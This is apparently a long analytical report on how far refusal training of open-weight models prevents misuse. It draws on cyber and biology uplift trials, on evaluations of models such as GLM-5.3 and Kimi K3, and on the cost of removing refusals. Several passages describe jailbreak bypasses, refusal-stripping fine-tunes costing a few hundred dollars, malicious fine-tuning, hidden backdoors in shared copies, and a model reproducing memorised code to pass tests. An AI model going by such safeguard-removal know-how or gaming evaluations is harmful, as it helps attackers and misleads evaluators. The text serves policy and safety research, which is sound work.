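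Epidemiologists use the same kind of average for diseases with several causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes a method by Eide and Gefeller, with chronic cough as the example. The attributable fraction is 41.2% for smoking alone and 51.2% for smoking and workplace dust together. If smoking is counted first, dust is credited with the remaining 10.0%. Counting dust first can give a different split, but the shares averaged over both orders still add up to 51.2%.

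Other rules for dividing jointly caused cases are possible. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) leaves the rule as an explicit choice because nobody can observe which causal mechanism produced a particular person's disease. Data can show how common jointly caused cases are likely to be, but someone still has to decide how to divide them.

All of this assumes that the three developers control the whole supply. If every attacker can already get an equally good refusal-removed copy elsewhere, the developers' tuning makes no difference and the Shapley value gives each of them zero. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide risk among the actions of interacting agents, and lists as one of its properties that an action gets no share if it makes no difference in any combination.

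### Which figure suits which decision

A regulator that could require all three developers to tune should use the joint figure of 30. A developer that can decide only for itself should use the expected effect of its own tuning, given what the others are likely to do. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that both others will tune, and that its own choice won't influence them, the expected effect is 7.5 incidents. If its tuning would persuade the others to follow, the effect is larger.

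The Shapley figure of 10 is more useful for deciding who should pay. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies the Shapley value to lawsuits in which several wrongdoers each did enough to cause the damage. If developers had to pay only for incidents their own tuning would have prevented, none of the three would owe anything, because attackers could always have used another model. Victims would get nothing, and no developer would have a financial reason to tune first.

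Splitting compensation by Shapley value changes that. If nobody tunes, each of the three developers owes compensation for 10 incidents. If tuning costs a developer as much as compensating for 6, one that tunes alone saves money, even though it prevents no incidents. The other two then owe for 15 incidents each, so a second has even more reason to tune, and the last would owe for all 30. All three therefore tune, at a combined cost equal to compensating for 18 incidents, and prevent 30. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds more generally that liability by Shapley value gives several injurers the right incentives, essentially because the victim receives full compensation. For open-weight models, the hard part would be establishing which models an attacker could have used.

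The objection to using the Shapley value more widely is that a developer's credit doesn't measure how many incidents its tuning would prevent. In this example, each developer's credit is 10, but tuning one model would never prevent exactly 10 incidents. Suppose a developer could spend the same money on fraud detection that prevents 4 incidents. If it knows that a rival won't tune, its own tuning would prevent none, so choosing tuning because 10 is more than 4 would be a mistake. Relying on the credit can also lead a developer to reject tuning when it is the better choice. If both rivals have already tuned, tuning would prevent 30 incidents, but a developer comparing the credit of 10 with fraud detection that prevents 15 would choose the fraud detection.

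In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues that these values are better than simple counterfactuals, which can produce paradoxes when several parties are involved. The three developers are a fair example. If each expects the others to leave their models untuned, each concludes that its own tuning is worthless, and 30 avoidable incidents follow. But the remedy is for them to consider the decision jointly and count the 30 incidents they would prevent by all tuning their models. Crediting a developer with preventing 10 incidents doesn't make its tuning prevent any if it acts alone.

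### Where attackers differ from diseases

Some assumptions behind these fractions are already doubtful in medicine, and they are more doubtful for AI misuse. One such assumption is that exposed and unexposed people are otherwise alike. Miettinen describes a study in which 35% of heart attacks appeared attributable to coffee, but cautions that the figure might reflect other factors associated with drinking coffee. If so, he would call those heart attacks "related" to coffee, not attributable to it.

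Skill could mislead researchers in the same way. Suppose skilled attackers succeed 25% of the time unaided and unskilled ones 5%, and the model multiplies anyone's chance by only 1.5. Of the 200 people who use it, 150 are skilled, compared with 75 of the 300 who don't. The users still cause 60 incidents and the others 30, so a researcher who ignored skill would again calculate a relative risk of 3 and an attributable fraction of 44%. That calculation assumes the users would have caused 20 incidents without the model, at the same 10% rate as the others, but they would have caused 40. The model therefore added 20 of the 90 incidents, so the true attributable fraction is 22%.

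After measuring skill and correcting the relative risk to 1.5, we still need to choose the right formula. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* warns that Levin's formula is guaranteed to be valid only when there is no confounding, meaning no outside factor that distorts the comparison. Here, Levin's formula gives 17% with a relative risk of 1.5, while Miettinen's version, which uses the share of incidents that involved the model, gives the correct 22%.

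Intent is harder to correct for than skill. Determined people may try more models and put more work into the attack, which would make each model look more dangerous than it is. A popular model could instead look less dangerous than it is if the most capable attackers avoid it because they don't need it. An experiment that assigns access at random can remove both biases, though only for the kinds of people willing to take part.

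The fractions also assume that the effect of exposure stays the same when circumstances change. Greenland and Robins give the example of the gene for phenylketonuria, which can lead to severe intellectual disability only if the diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. If everyone in a population eats little of it, the fraction of disability attributable to the gene approaches zero. A model's relative risk similarly depends on circumstances. If the 300 attackers without the model get another one that doubles their success, the relative risk of the original falls from 3 to 1.5, even though the original hasn't changed.

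Mansournia and Altman add the assumption that removing an exposure leaves other risk factors alone, and note that people who stop smoking may also drink less. With attackers, such changes are the main thing to estimate. They can also spread between people. An attacker who meets a refusal may build and publish a workaround, raising the success of people who never used the original model, whereas a smoker who quits doesn't alter anyone else's lungs.

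The last requirement is a well-defined alternative. Greenland (2005) argues in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* that an effect is always a contrast between two actions in the same population. Smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, and can prevent it compared with smoking two packs. The effect also depends on how the change comes about. A heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54 might have lived much longer if he had never smoked. If chemotherapy had cured the cancer instead, he might have died soon afterwards of a heart attack that smoking had also helped to cause.

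"Without the model" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that the developer never released the model, released it with refusal training, or withdrew the download page after six months. Only the first leaves attackers with no weights to modify. A comparison of users and non-users can't distinguish these three cases, so it can't measure the effect of refusal training. Greenland concludes that figures meant to guide policy should describe actions someone can take, because projections based on simply removing a problem are "grossly overoptimistic".

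*Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*, a study of Nigeria, shows one way to follow that advice. It calculates the effect of eliminating each risk factor, which it treats as unrealistic, and the effect of reaching a level that earlier evidence suggests is achievable. A comparable exercise for open-weight models would estimate how much less harm there would be if every developer tuned its next release as thoroughly as the most careful one does now, while existing models and copies with their refusals removed stayed in circulation.

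## Controlled tests of what substitutes can do

Substitute effectiveness, e, is the quantity in the formula that laboratory tests can come closest to measuring. Testers can give two models the same task and compare how often each succeeds, or give the models to people and compare how well the people do. Most recent tests concern cyberattacks, where a computer can check whether the attack worked, and a few concern biology. Nobody designed these tests to estimate e, so it takes care to work out which model in a comparison corresponds to the untuned release and which to the substitute.

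### Open models against closed ones

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest 8 normally require ten or more years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

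AISI also ran the models on a "cyber range", a simulated company network of about 20 machines with weaknesses built in. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for cyber tasks.

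AISI concluded from the two tests that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It gave the range less weight than the short tasks because it had fewer ranges and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

The gap looked wider when testers measured whether models could complete an attack. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 later in July. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one run out of ten, and the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The testers also used ExploitBench, in which models try to write code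 that exploits 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models earn credit for each stage on the way to taking control of the target. The leading closed models took control on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

A month later Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which came much closer. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April because of its skill at building exploits. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a ratio of 0.89 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If the attempts were independent, the data would be compatible with a true ratio from about 0.6 to 1.3, and repeated attempts on the same flaws would widen that range.

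Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has a commercial interest in how dangerous its open rivals appear. But the US government's estimate is similar. The government rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

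The gap between open and closed models was again larger on long attacks. Irregular, a security research firm, gave GLM-5.3 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, adds that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, about eight months before GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since become the leading open model, and in November, as the first section described, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks.

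A lag in months shows roughly how long defenders have before a downloadable model reaches the level of today's closed ones, and so how soon a very capable open release will lose its lead. It does not give a value of e. Someone refused by a new open model can't simply turn to a closed one of the same strength. The simple bypasses that Fasano and colleagues used on GLM-5.3 all failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. For many attackers, the practical alternatives are other open models and modified copies of the one that refused them.

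### New open models against older ones

Comparing a new open-weight model with an older one comes much closer to measuring e. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 suit this comparison. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, they have the same 700-billion-parameter base model, and Zhipu attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement to further training after the base stage. GLM-5.2 is therefore almost literally an older checkpoint of GLM-5.3.

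Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the older GLM-5.2 solved none of the multi-stage scenarios. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to carry the attack through. On short, self-contained tasks, though, it showed technical depth comparable to that of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

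The table sets out these results together with those for Kimi K3, treating GLM-5.2 as the substitute each time.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Newer open model | GLM-5.2 as a fraction of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score, with credit for partial progress (CAISI) | 24% | Kimi K3: 32% | 0.75 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack (CAISI) | 11 | Kimi K3: 17 | 0.65 |
| Developing attack code (日本時事新聞) | – | GLM-5.3: more than double | below 0.5 |
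| Multi-stage scenarios completed at least once (Irregular, Pogorelec) | none | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | 0 |

How good a substitute GLM-5.2 is depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who wants help with one piece of code might lose little by using it, so e would be close to 1, but e could be close to 0 for an attacker who needs the model to run a whole intrusion. Tuning a new model can therefore help most against attacks that only the new model can complete, as long as no one has published a copy of it with its refusals removed.

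None of these models had strong refusals to begin with. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, even though the firm used the official release. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's short tasks, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals. When Fasano and colleagues simulated attacks on GLM-5.3, simple methods bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts.

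Because GLM-5.3 rarely refuses, a test of the released model is nearly a test of the untuned one, which makes e easier to estimate. Tuning also probably prevented little harm of this kind, even though the older checkpoint was a much weaker alternative. Attackers who are rarely refused have little reason to leave GLM-5.3, so the leaving share, d, would be low.

### gpt-oss after training for misuse

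OpenAI published the study by Wallace et al. in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. The researchers used what they call malicious fine-tuning to make the model as dangerous as possible. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text.

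OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions the company wanted to answer before release. The first was whether further training could bring gpt-oss-120b up to "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's risk framework, for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks. It did not, even with OpenAI's training methods, and the modified model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the threshold. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology evaluations.

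This is a good design for measuring what the release adds. It assumes that capable attackers will modify the model, and it compares the modified version with what they already have. The released version's refusals don't affect that comparison, so the modified gpt-oss would probably have scored about the same whether OpenAI had trained the original to refuse very thoroughly or not at all.

The study does help estimate e, since it compares something close to an untuned gpt-oss with its rivals. If an existing open model is 95% as useful to an attacker and complies with harmful requests, e is 0.95. If everyone who leaves gpt-oss switches to that model, refusals prevent only 5% of the harm from those people. If half of them give up instead, refusals prevent 52.5% of it. So even when a study finds that a release adds little risk, the tuning could be preventing almost none of this harm or quite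 a lot of it. Only evidence about what people do after a refusal can narrow that range.

### Base models

If a safety-tuned model refuses a request, an attacker could turn to a base model, which has had no refusal training. But a base model only continues text, so it doesn't comply with requests the way a tuned model with its refusals removed does. Touvron and colleagues gave the Llama 2 base models a standard set of prompts about minority groups, and between 21% and 26% of the continuations were toxic, depending on the size of the model. For the chat versions, the figure was practically zero. The base models continued the other prompts in non-toxic ways rather than refusing them, and a user who wanted toxic text could have tried again or written a more leading prompt.

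That test measures how readily a model produces harmful output, which is very different from how useful it is to an attacker. The evidence on usefulness is indirect. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, but GLM-5.3 was far better at attacks because of Zhipu's post-training. An attacker starting from the base model would have neither model's post-training. For work that requires a model to plan, run programs and correct its own mistakes over many hours, e for a base model may be very low unless the attacker can afford to train it. For abusive text or a fake product review, e could be close to 1, because a few examples in the prompt may be all the guidance the model needs.

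These are inferences, because AISI, CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular all tested models that had been through post-training. A simple direct test would be to give the same harmless stand-ins for harmful tasks to one developer's base model, the tuned version, and a copy of the tuned version with its refusals removed, then score how often each model attempts the tasks and how good the results are. This would also show how much of the base model's disadvantage a skilled user can make up with careful prompting.

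### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

Unlike comparisons between models, the biology trials include people using the models. They also provide the baseline that the 2023 event at MIT lacked.

The largest test took place in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (separate filters for dangerous requests) switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols,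 and had to work out which materials to ask for.

The main measure was how many people completed all three of the central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate difference in either direction. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also reached this goal about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models succeeded.

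Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were most useful when participants needed step-by-step instructions. They were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

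Novices gained far more from models on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without language models on biology benchmarks. Both groups had internet access. Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score was 0.277 with models and 0.051 without. On a test about human pathogens, it was 0.413 with models and 0.104 without. The exception was a long-form virology task, on which the group without models scored slightly higher, at 0.582 against 0.534.

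Both trials can be read as estimates of e for someone who turns to search engines after a model refuses to help. Here e is the success rate without a model divided by the success rate with one. It is about 0.3 in the computer-based trial and about 0.7 in the laboratory trial, with an interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.35 for the latter. If every would-be attacker left the tuned model and used only the internet, refusals would prevent about 70% of their successes by the first estimate and about 30% by the second.

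Web search alone is usually the weakest fallback, because someone who finds another model can still use the internet. So these figures are best treated as a lower bound on e, with the true value for an open-weight substitute between that bound and 1. A bad enough model could put e below the bound by misleading its user, as the incorrect DNA sequences suggest.

The laboratory result is the better guide to physical attacks, but the trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. If newer models help novices more with lab work, attacks will require less skill and refusals could prevent more harm. The trial is also a poor guide to people with training, who would start further along and might need help only with the steps that most of the novices failed.

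Neither trial included an open-weight substitute as a separate arm. Participants in the laboratory trial could switch between the three companies' models, but the organisers blocked all others. The two experiments from early 2024 that Kapoor and colleagues cited also lacked such an arm in effect, since both compared a language model with the internet. These comparisons measure uplift, the increase in success that a tool provides. Uplift is the right quantity for deciding whether a model is dangerous. But it would be the same whether the next-best open model was nearly as good or useless, and the value of refusals depends heavily on which is true.

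### From test scores to real attacks

Two models with equal scores can still differ in how often they would succeed in a real attack, partly because attacks take several steps. If ten steps must all work, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 60% of its attempts, while a model that gets each right 90% of the time completes 35%. The second model's success rate is 0.95 of the first's on single steps, but 0.58 on the whole attack. This probably helps explain why GLM-5.2 looked so much weaker in Irregular's scenarios than on its short tasks. Partial credit can hide the same difference. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a third higher than GLM-5.2's 24%, but did not complete a single exploit.

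Retries, by contrast, narrow the gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed model. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one run out of ten and the closed model in seven out of ten, so the ratio of their success rates on a single attempt was 0.14. If each run is independent, ten runs give Kimi K3 a 65% chance of at least one success, while the closed model is almost certain to succeed, so the ratio rises to 0.65. Since e describes an attacker's chance of causing harm, the ratio for repeated attempts is the right one to use for an attacker who can keep trying.

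Open models can make retries very cheap. AISI put the price of one full run on its range at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. On the short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could make 44 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Retries don't help at a step the model never gets past, and on a real network each failed attempt may alert someone. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they probably overstate any model's success and make retrying look safer than it is.

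Some of the successes may not reflect an ability to attack anything new. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code. According to Pogorelec, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original can spot what has changed, which breaks no rule but would not help with private software it has never seen. Irregular has found the same behavior in closed models, so correcting for it would lower the scores of both open and closed models, but nobody knows whether it would lower them equally.

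Scores also depend on the software that supplies the model's tools and manages its work. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security firm Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, level with some closed set-ups. Claude Opus running in Graphistry's own software solved 35. According to its page for *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu ran one cyber benchmark inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with no time limit on any task. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An organised criminal group may do better than these testers, and a casual user worse, which is another reason to estimate e separately for each group of attackers.

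Benchmark scores also don't measure whether anyone will use the ability. By early October 2026, more than a month after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, Blanco could cite no serious attack publicly attributed to the model.

### The missing four-arm trial

No published trial compares the options that an attacker has after a refusal. A suitable one would assign people at random to four arms:

- the new model without refusal training
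- the best existing open-weight substitute
- the internet with no AI model
- the new model with its refusals, as released.

Everyone would have ordinary internet access. People in the first three arms would have to stay with the tools they were given. Those in the last arm would need to be free to reword their requests, look for another model, fall back on web search or stop, because the purpose is to find out what refusals achieve when people have alternatives.

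Invented results show how the arms fit together. Suppose each arm has 100 people.

| Arm | Successes out of 100 | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| New model, untuned | 30 | Baseline for the other arms |
| Best existing open substitute | 24 | e = 0.8 for this substitute |
| Internet only | 15 | e = 0.5 for web search |
| New model, tuned, with freedom to leave | about 21 | Refusals prevent about 9 successes |

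In the tuned arm, 40 people stay with the model and get what they need by rewording their requests, 30 move to the open substitute, 10 carry on with web search and 20 give up. The expected number of successes is 12 among those who stay, 7.2 among those who move to the substitute and 1.5 among those who use web search, or 20.7 in total. Refusals therefore prevent 9.3 of the 30 successes, or 31%. The formula gives the same answer, with d at 0.6, s at two-thirds and an average e of 0.725.

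If the organisers had not let people leave the tuned model, only the 40 who managed to reword their requests could have succeeded. The organisers would have recorded 12 successes and concluded that refusals prevented 18, almost twice the true number. If they had run only the untuned and internet-only arms, as existing trials do, they would have learned that the model doubles success but could not have measured how much its refusals prevent.

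The trial would be hard to run. The tasks must be harmless, but a tuned model doesn't refuse harmless tasks. The organisers would have to train it to refuse the harmless stand-in topic as firmly as it refuses the dangerous one, and check that the refusals were equally easy to get around. Since a real attacker could download a copy with the refusals removed, they would also need to supply such copies without teaching the participants a skill they could misuse later.

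Such a trial would also need many people. If the untuned model gives a 60% success rate and the substitute 54%, e is 0.9. Reliably telling those two rates apart takes more than 1,000 people in each arm, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance. Hong and colleagues had 77 and 76, and their trial took eight weeks. Counting the steps that people complete, instead of only final success, would reduce the number needed. Running part of the trial without people would also reduce it. For cyberattacks, testers can run the untuned model and the substitute hundreds of times without human participants, and use participants only to find out what people do when a model refuses.

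Even then, the trial would give a better estimate of e than of d or s. Volunteers who have signed up for eight weeks of laboratory work have more reason to persist than a bored teenager does. They also aren't committing a crime, which might make a real attacker lose their nerve, and they don't stand to gain a large sum of money if they succeed.

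## What it costs to get round refusal training, and whether the cost deters

The difficulty of getting round a tuned model's refusals partly determines how many attackers stop using it, and how many of those switch to another model. Attackers may need money, time or skill, or may have to accept a model that works less well. Money is the easiest of these to measure, and the sums are small.

### Measured costs

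Early results came from Llama 2. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter chat model for under $200 of computing, and another that undid a model's safety training with only about 100 training examples. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article on tests by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, reports that a modification costing under $200 left a 70-billion-parameter model refusing roughly 1% of the time.

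The cost of removing refusals seems to have risen little as models have grown. *Kimi K2.5*, a machine-drafted summary of an independent evaluation, reports that one tester spent under $500 on computing and about ten hours of work to cut refusals from 100% to 5% in Moonshot AI's much larger Kimi K2.5, which kept its core capabilities. That account is second-hand, but it fits the other evidence. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have stripped the refusals from large open models within days of release. In July, nobody outside Moonshot AI could say whether the still larger Kimi K3 would resist the same treatment.

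Official assessments agree. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in August 2025 that safeguards on open-weight models can be "quickly and cheaply removed". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, found that fewer than 100 examples can reverse even "unlearning", a kind of training meant to make a model lose dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues think that a safeguard strong enough to withstand thousands of steps of further training might still cost an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars. (A step is one small adjustment of the model's weights.)

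The skill required is harder to measure. Work that takes a specialist ten hours may take a beginner months, and none of these figures includes the time the specialist spent learning. But some people weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that further training on ordinary, harmless data can erode them, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may end up with one that refuses less.

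Finally, removing a model's refusals can make it less capable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, searching each time for the version that most weakened refusals. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They excluded any version that lost more than a tenth of the original model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Even with that limit, every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of modification. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. A few trials on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave 0.86 to 0.93, so size offered no obvious protection.

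Careless removal damages a model far more. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit and maximised the harmfulness score, one version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test, so it would agree to almost anything but be of little use. *Guardrails Under Test* also reports that removal often degrades the largest models. Substitute effectiveness, e, is therefore probably a little below 1 for a well-made copy on single questions. It may be lower for long attacks, where small losses compound with each step, but the knowledge test doesn't measure that.

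### A cost that one person pays for everyone

An attacker who gets round refusals by rewording requests has to do so again for each task, but one person can remove the refusals from a model and share the copy with others. If removal costs C and n people share the copy, the cost per person is C/n, plus the cost of finding, checking and running it.

Suppose removing refusal training takes $500 of computing and ten hours of work at $50 an hour, so the cost of removal, C, is $1,000. Someone who wants a ready-made copy spends $20 worth of time finding it, $10 worth checking that it works and $30 on rented computing, or $60 in all. Someone who makes a copy for private use pays only for the removal and the rented computing.

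| People sharing the copy | Each person's share of C | Total cost each | Total cost each if C were $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (makes it) | $1,000 | $1,030 | $10,030 |
| 10 | $100 | $160 | $1,060 |
| 1,000 | $1 | $61 | $70 |
| 100,000 | $0.01 | $60.01 | $60.10 |

If removing refusal training costs $1,000, a developer that made it ten times as expensive would add $9,000 to the costs of someone working alone, but only $9 each for 1,000 people sharing a copy. A website that made copies take an hour longer to find would add $20 to each person's costs, if their time is worth $20 an hour, however many people shared a copy.

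People who download a copy rarely pay any share of C, because the maker pays all of it and gives the copy away, out of principle, for reputation or for fun. C matters mainly because it determines whether anyone will pay it, and how soon. Plenty of hobbyists can spend $1,000, but far fewer would spend $1 million on something they meant to give away. A criminal group might spend that much if it could sell access.

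### Finding, running and trusting a copy

Once a stripped copy exists, only the $60 cost is left to deter anyone. Finding a copy is usually the smallest part of the effort, since stripped versions sit on the same public sites as the originals, according to *Guardrails Under Test*. We would need to look at records of real misuse to learn how many stripped copies there are and who downloads them.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the largest models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe estimated that running GLM-5.2 privately takes eight H200 data-centre chips, though compressed versions would need less hardware. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large to run at home.

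Not all of that expense results from refusal training. A criminal group that would have run the untuned model on its own machines needs the same machines for the modified copy, so refusal training adds nothing to its hardware costs. It can add to the costs of people who use open models through a hosting company. If the developer had released the model without refusals, such a company might have served it to them. Because the official version refuses, they have to rent machines and set up a modified copy themselves, or find a host willing to serve one. Saxe expects a black market in such hosting. If it develops, an attacker will need an account and some money but no hardware.

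Buyers in that market would have to trust the seller. The stripped Qwen3 that lost most of its knowledge would have looked like a complete success to anyone who checked only whether it refused. Casper and colleagues point out that when a model passes between many people, any of them can add harmful behaviour, including hidden backdoors. An underground host can also read its customers' requests, just as OpenAI can, and may rob or blackmail them. Organised attackers can test a copy before relying on it, but a beginner would struggle to tell whether the copy is good or its answers are right.

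### Why many feasible attacks never happen

An attack that costs only $60 to set up won't necessarily be carried out. Security experts often assume that an attacker will find the weakest link in anyone's defences, which may be true of an attacker with one chosen victim. But *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, by Florêncio and Herley, argues that large-scale attacks must be profitable on average, after counting the cost of failed attempts.

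Profit margins on a scam can be tight. In a hypothetical case, a fraudster uses a model to write and send a million personalised messages at a cost of 2 cents each, or $20,000 in total. Fifty people each lose $500, so the fraudster takes in $25,000 and makes a profit of $5,000.

- If the tuned model balks at one message in a hundred, and putting each one right takes $1 worth of someone's time, that adds $10,000. The scam now loses $5,000.
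- If the fraudster pays $60 for a refusal-removed copy that works just as well, the profit is $4,940.
- If the copy is slightly less persuasive and only 45 people fall for it, the profit is halved, to about $2,440. With 39 victims, the scam loses money.

A cost of one cent per target can therefore stop a large attacker, while a one-time cost of $60 or even $1,000 hardly matters. Refusal training on its own imposes a cost per target, but an attacker who makes a copy of the model with refusals removed pays only once. Any loss of quality in the copy still affects every target, so in this example a 10% loss of persuasiveness protects the public more than the cost of making the copy.

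Small operators, by contrast, can't spread the setup cost over many victims. A cost of $60 may well put off someone hoping to cheat one neighbour out of $100. Once good copies appear, refusals probably do more to deter small operators than large ones.

Florêncio and Herley's argument doesn't apply to removing the refusals themselves, because only one person has to succeed. It also offers little reassurance about terrorism or revenge, where the attacker isn't trying to make money on average.

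### The dispute over friction

Defenders of refusal training usually argue first that it deters impulsive misuse. An angry teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate is unlikely to rent a server. The best evidence that small obstacles can stop people acting on impulse comes from studies of suicide and crime, which a later section covers. Critics answer that impulsive users were never the main danger, which is right for biological weapons but much less convincing for harassment and petty fraud.

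Friction may delay more determined people, lead them to make mistakes and expose them. Police operations against cybercrime offer a comparison. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes several malware services that came back after an international police operation disrupted them, one within three months and another within about five. The disruption still had lasting effects. When police took down Rhadamanthys, a program for stealing passwords and other data, in November 2025, its customers could find alternatives but had to spend time rebuilding their attacks around them. Criminals also became more suspicious of one another and more careful about whom they sold to.

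But the comparison makes refusal training look more effective than it is. Police can take a service down again when it returns, as they did with two of these, whereas the developer of an open model gets only one attempt. Once attackers have downloaded a copy with the refusals removed, they don't need to deal with anyone else. Saxe argues that closed providers had been discouraging attackers more by keeping records than by refusing requests, because anyone caught later would have left a record of their methods and targets. Refusals in an open model can't make the attack itself visible, though they may force an attacker to take one visible step, such as asking around for a copy or paying a stranger to host it.

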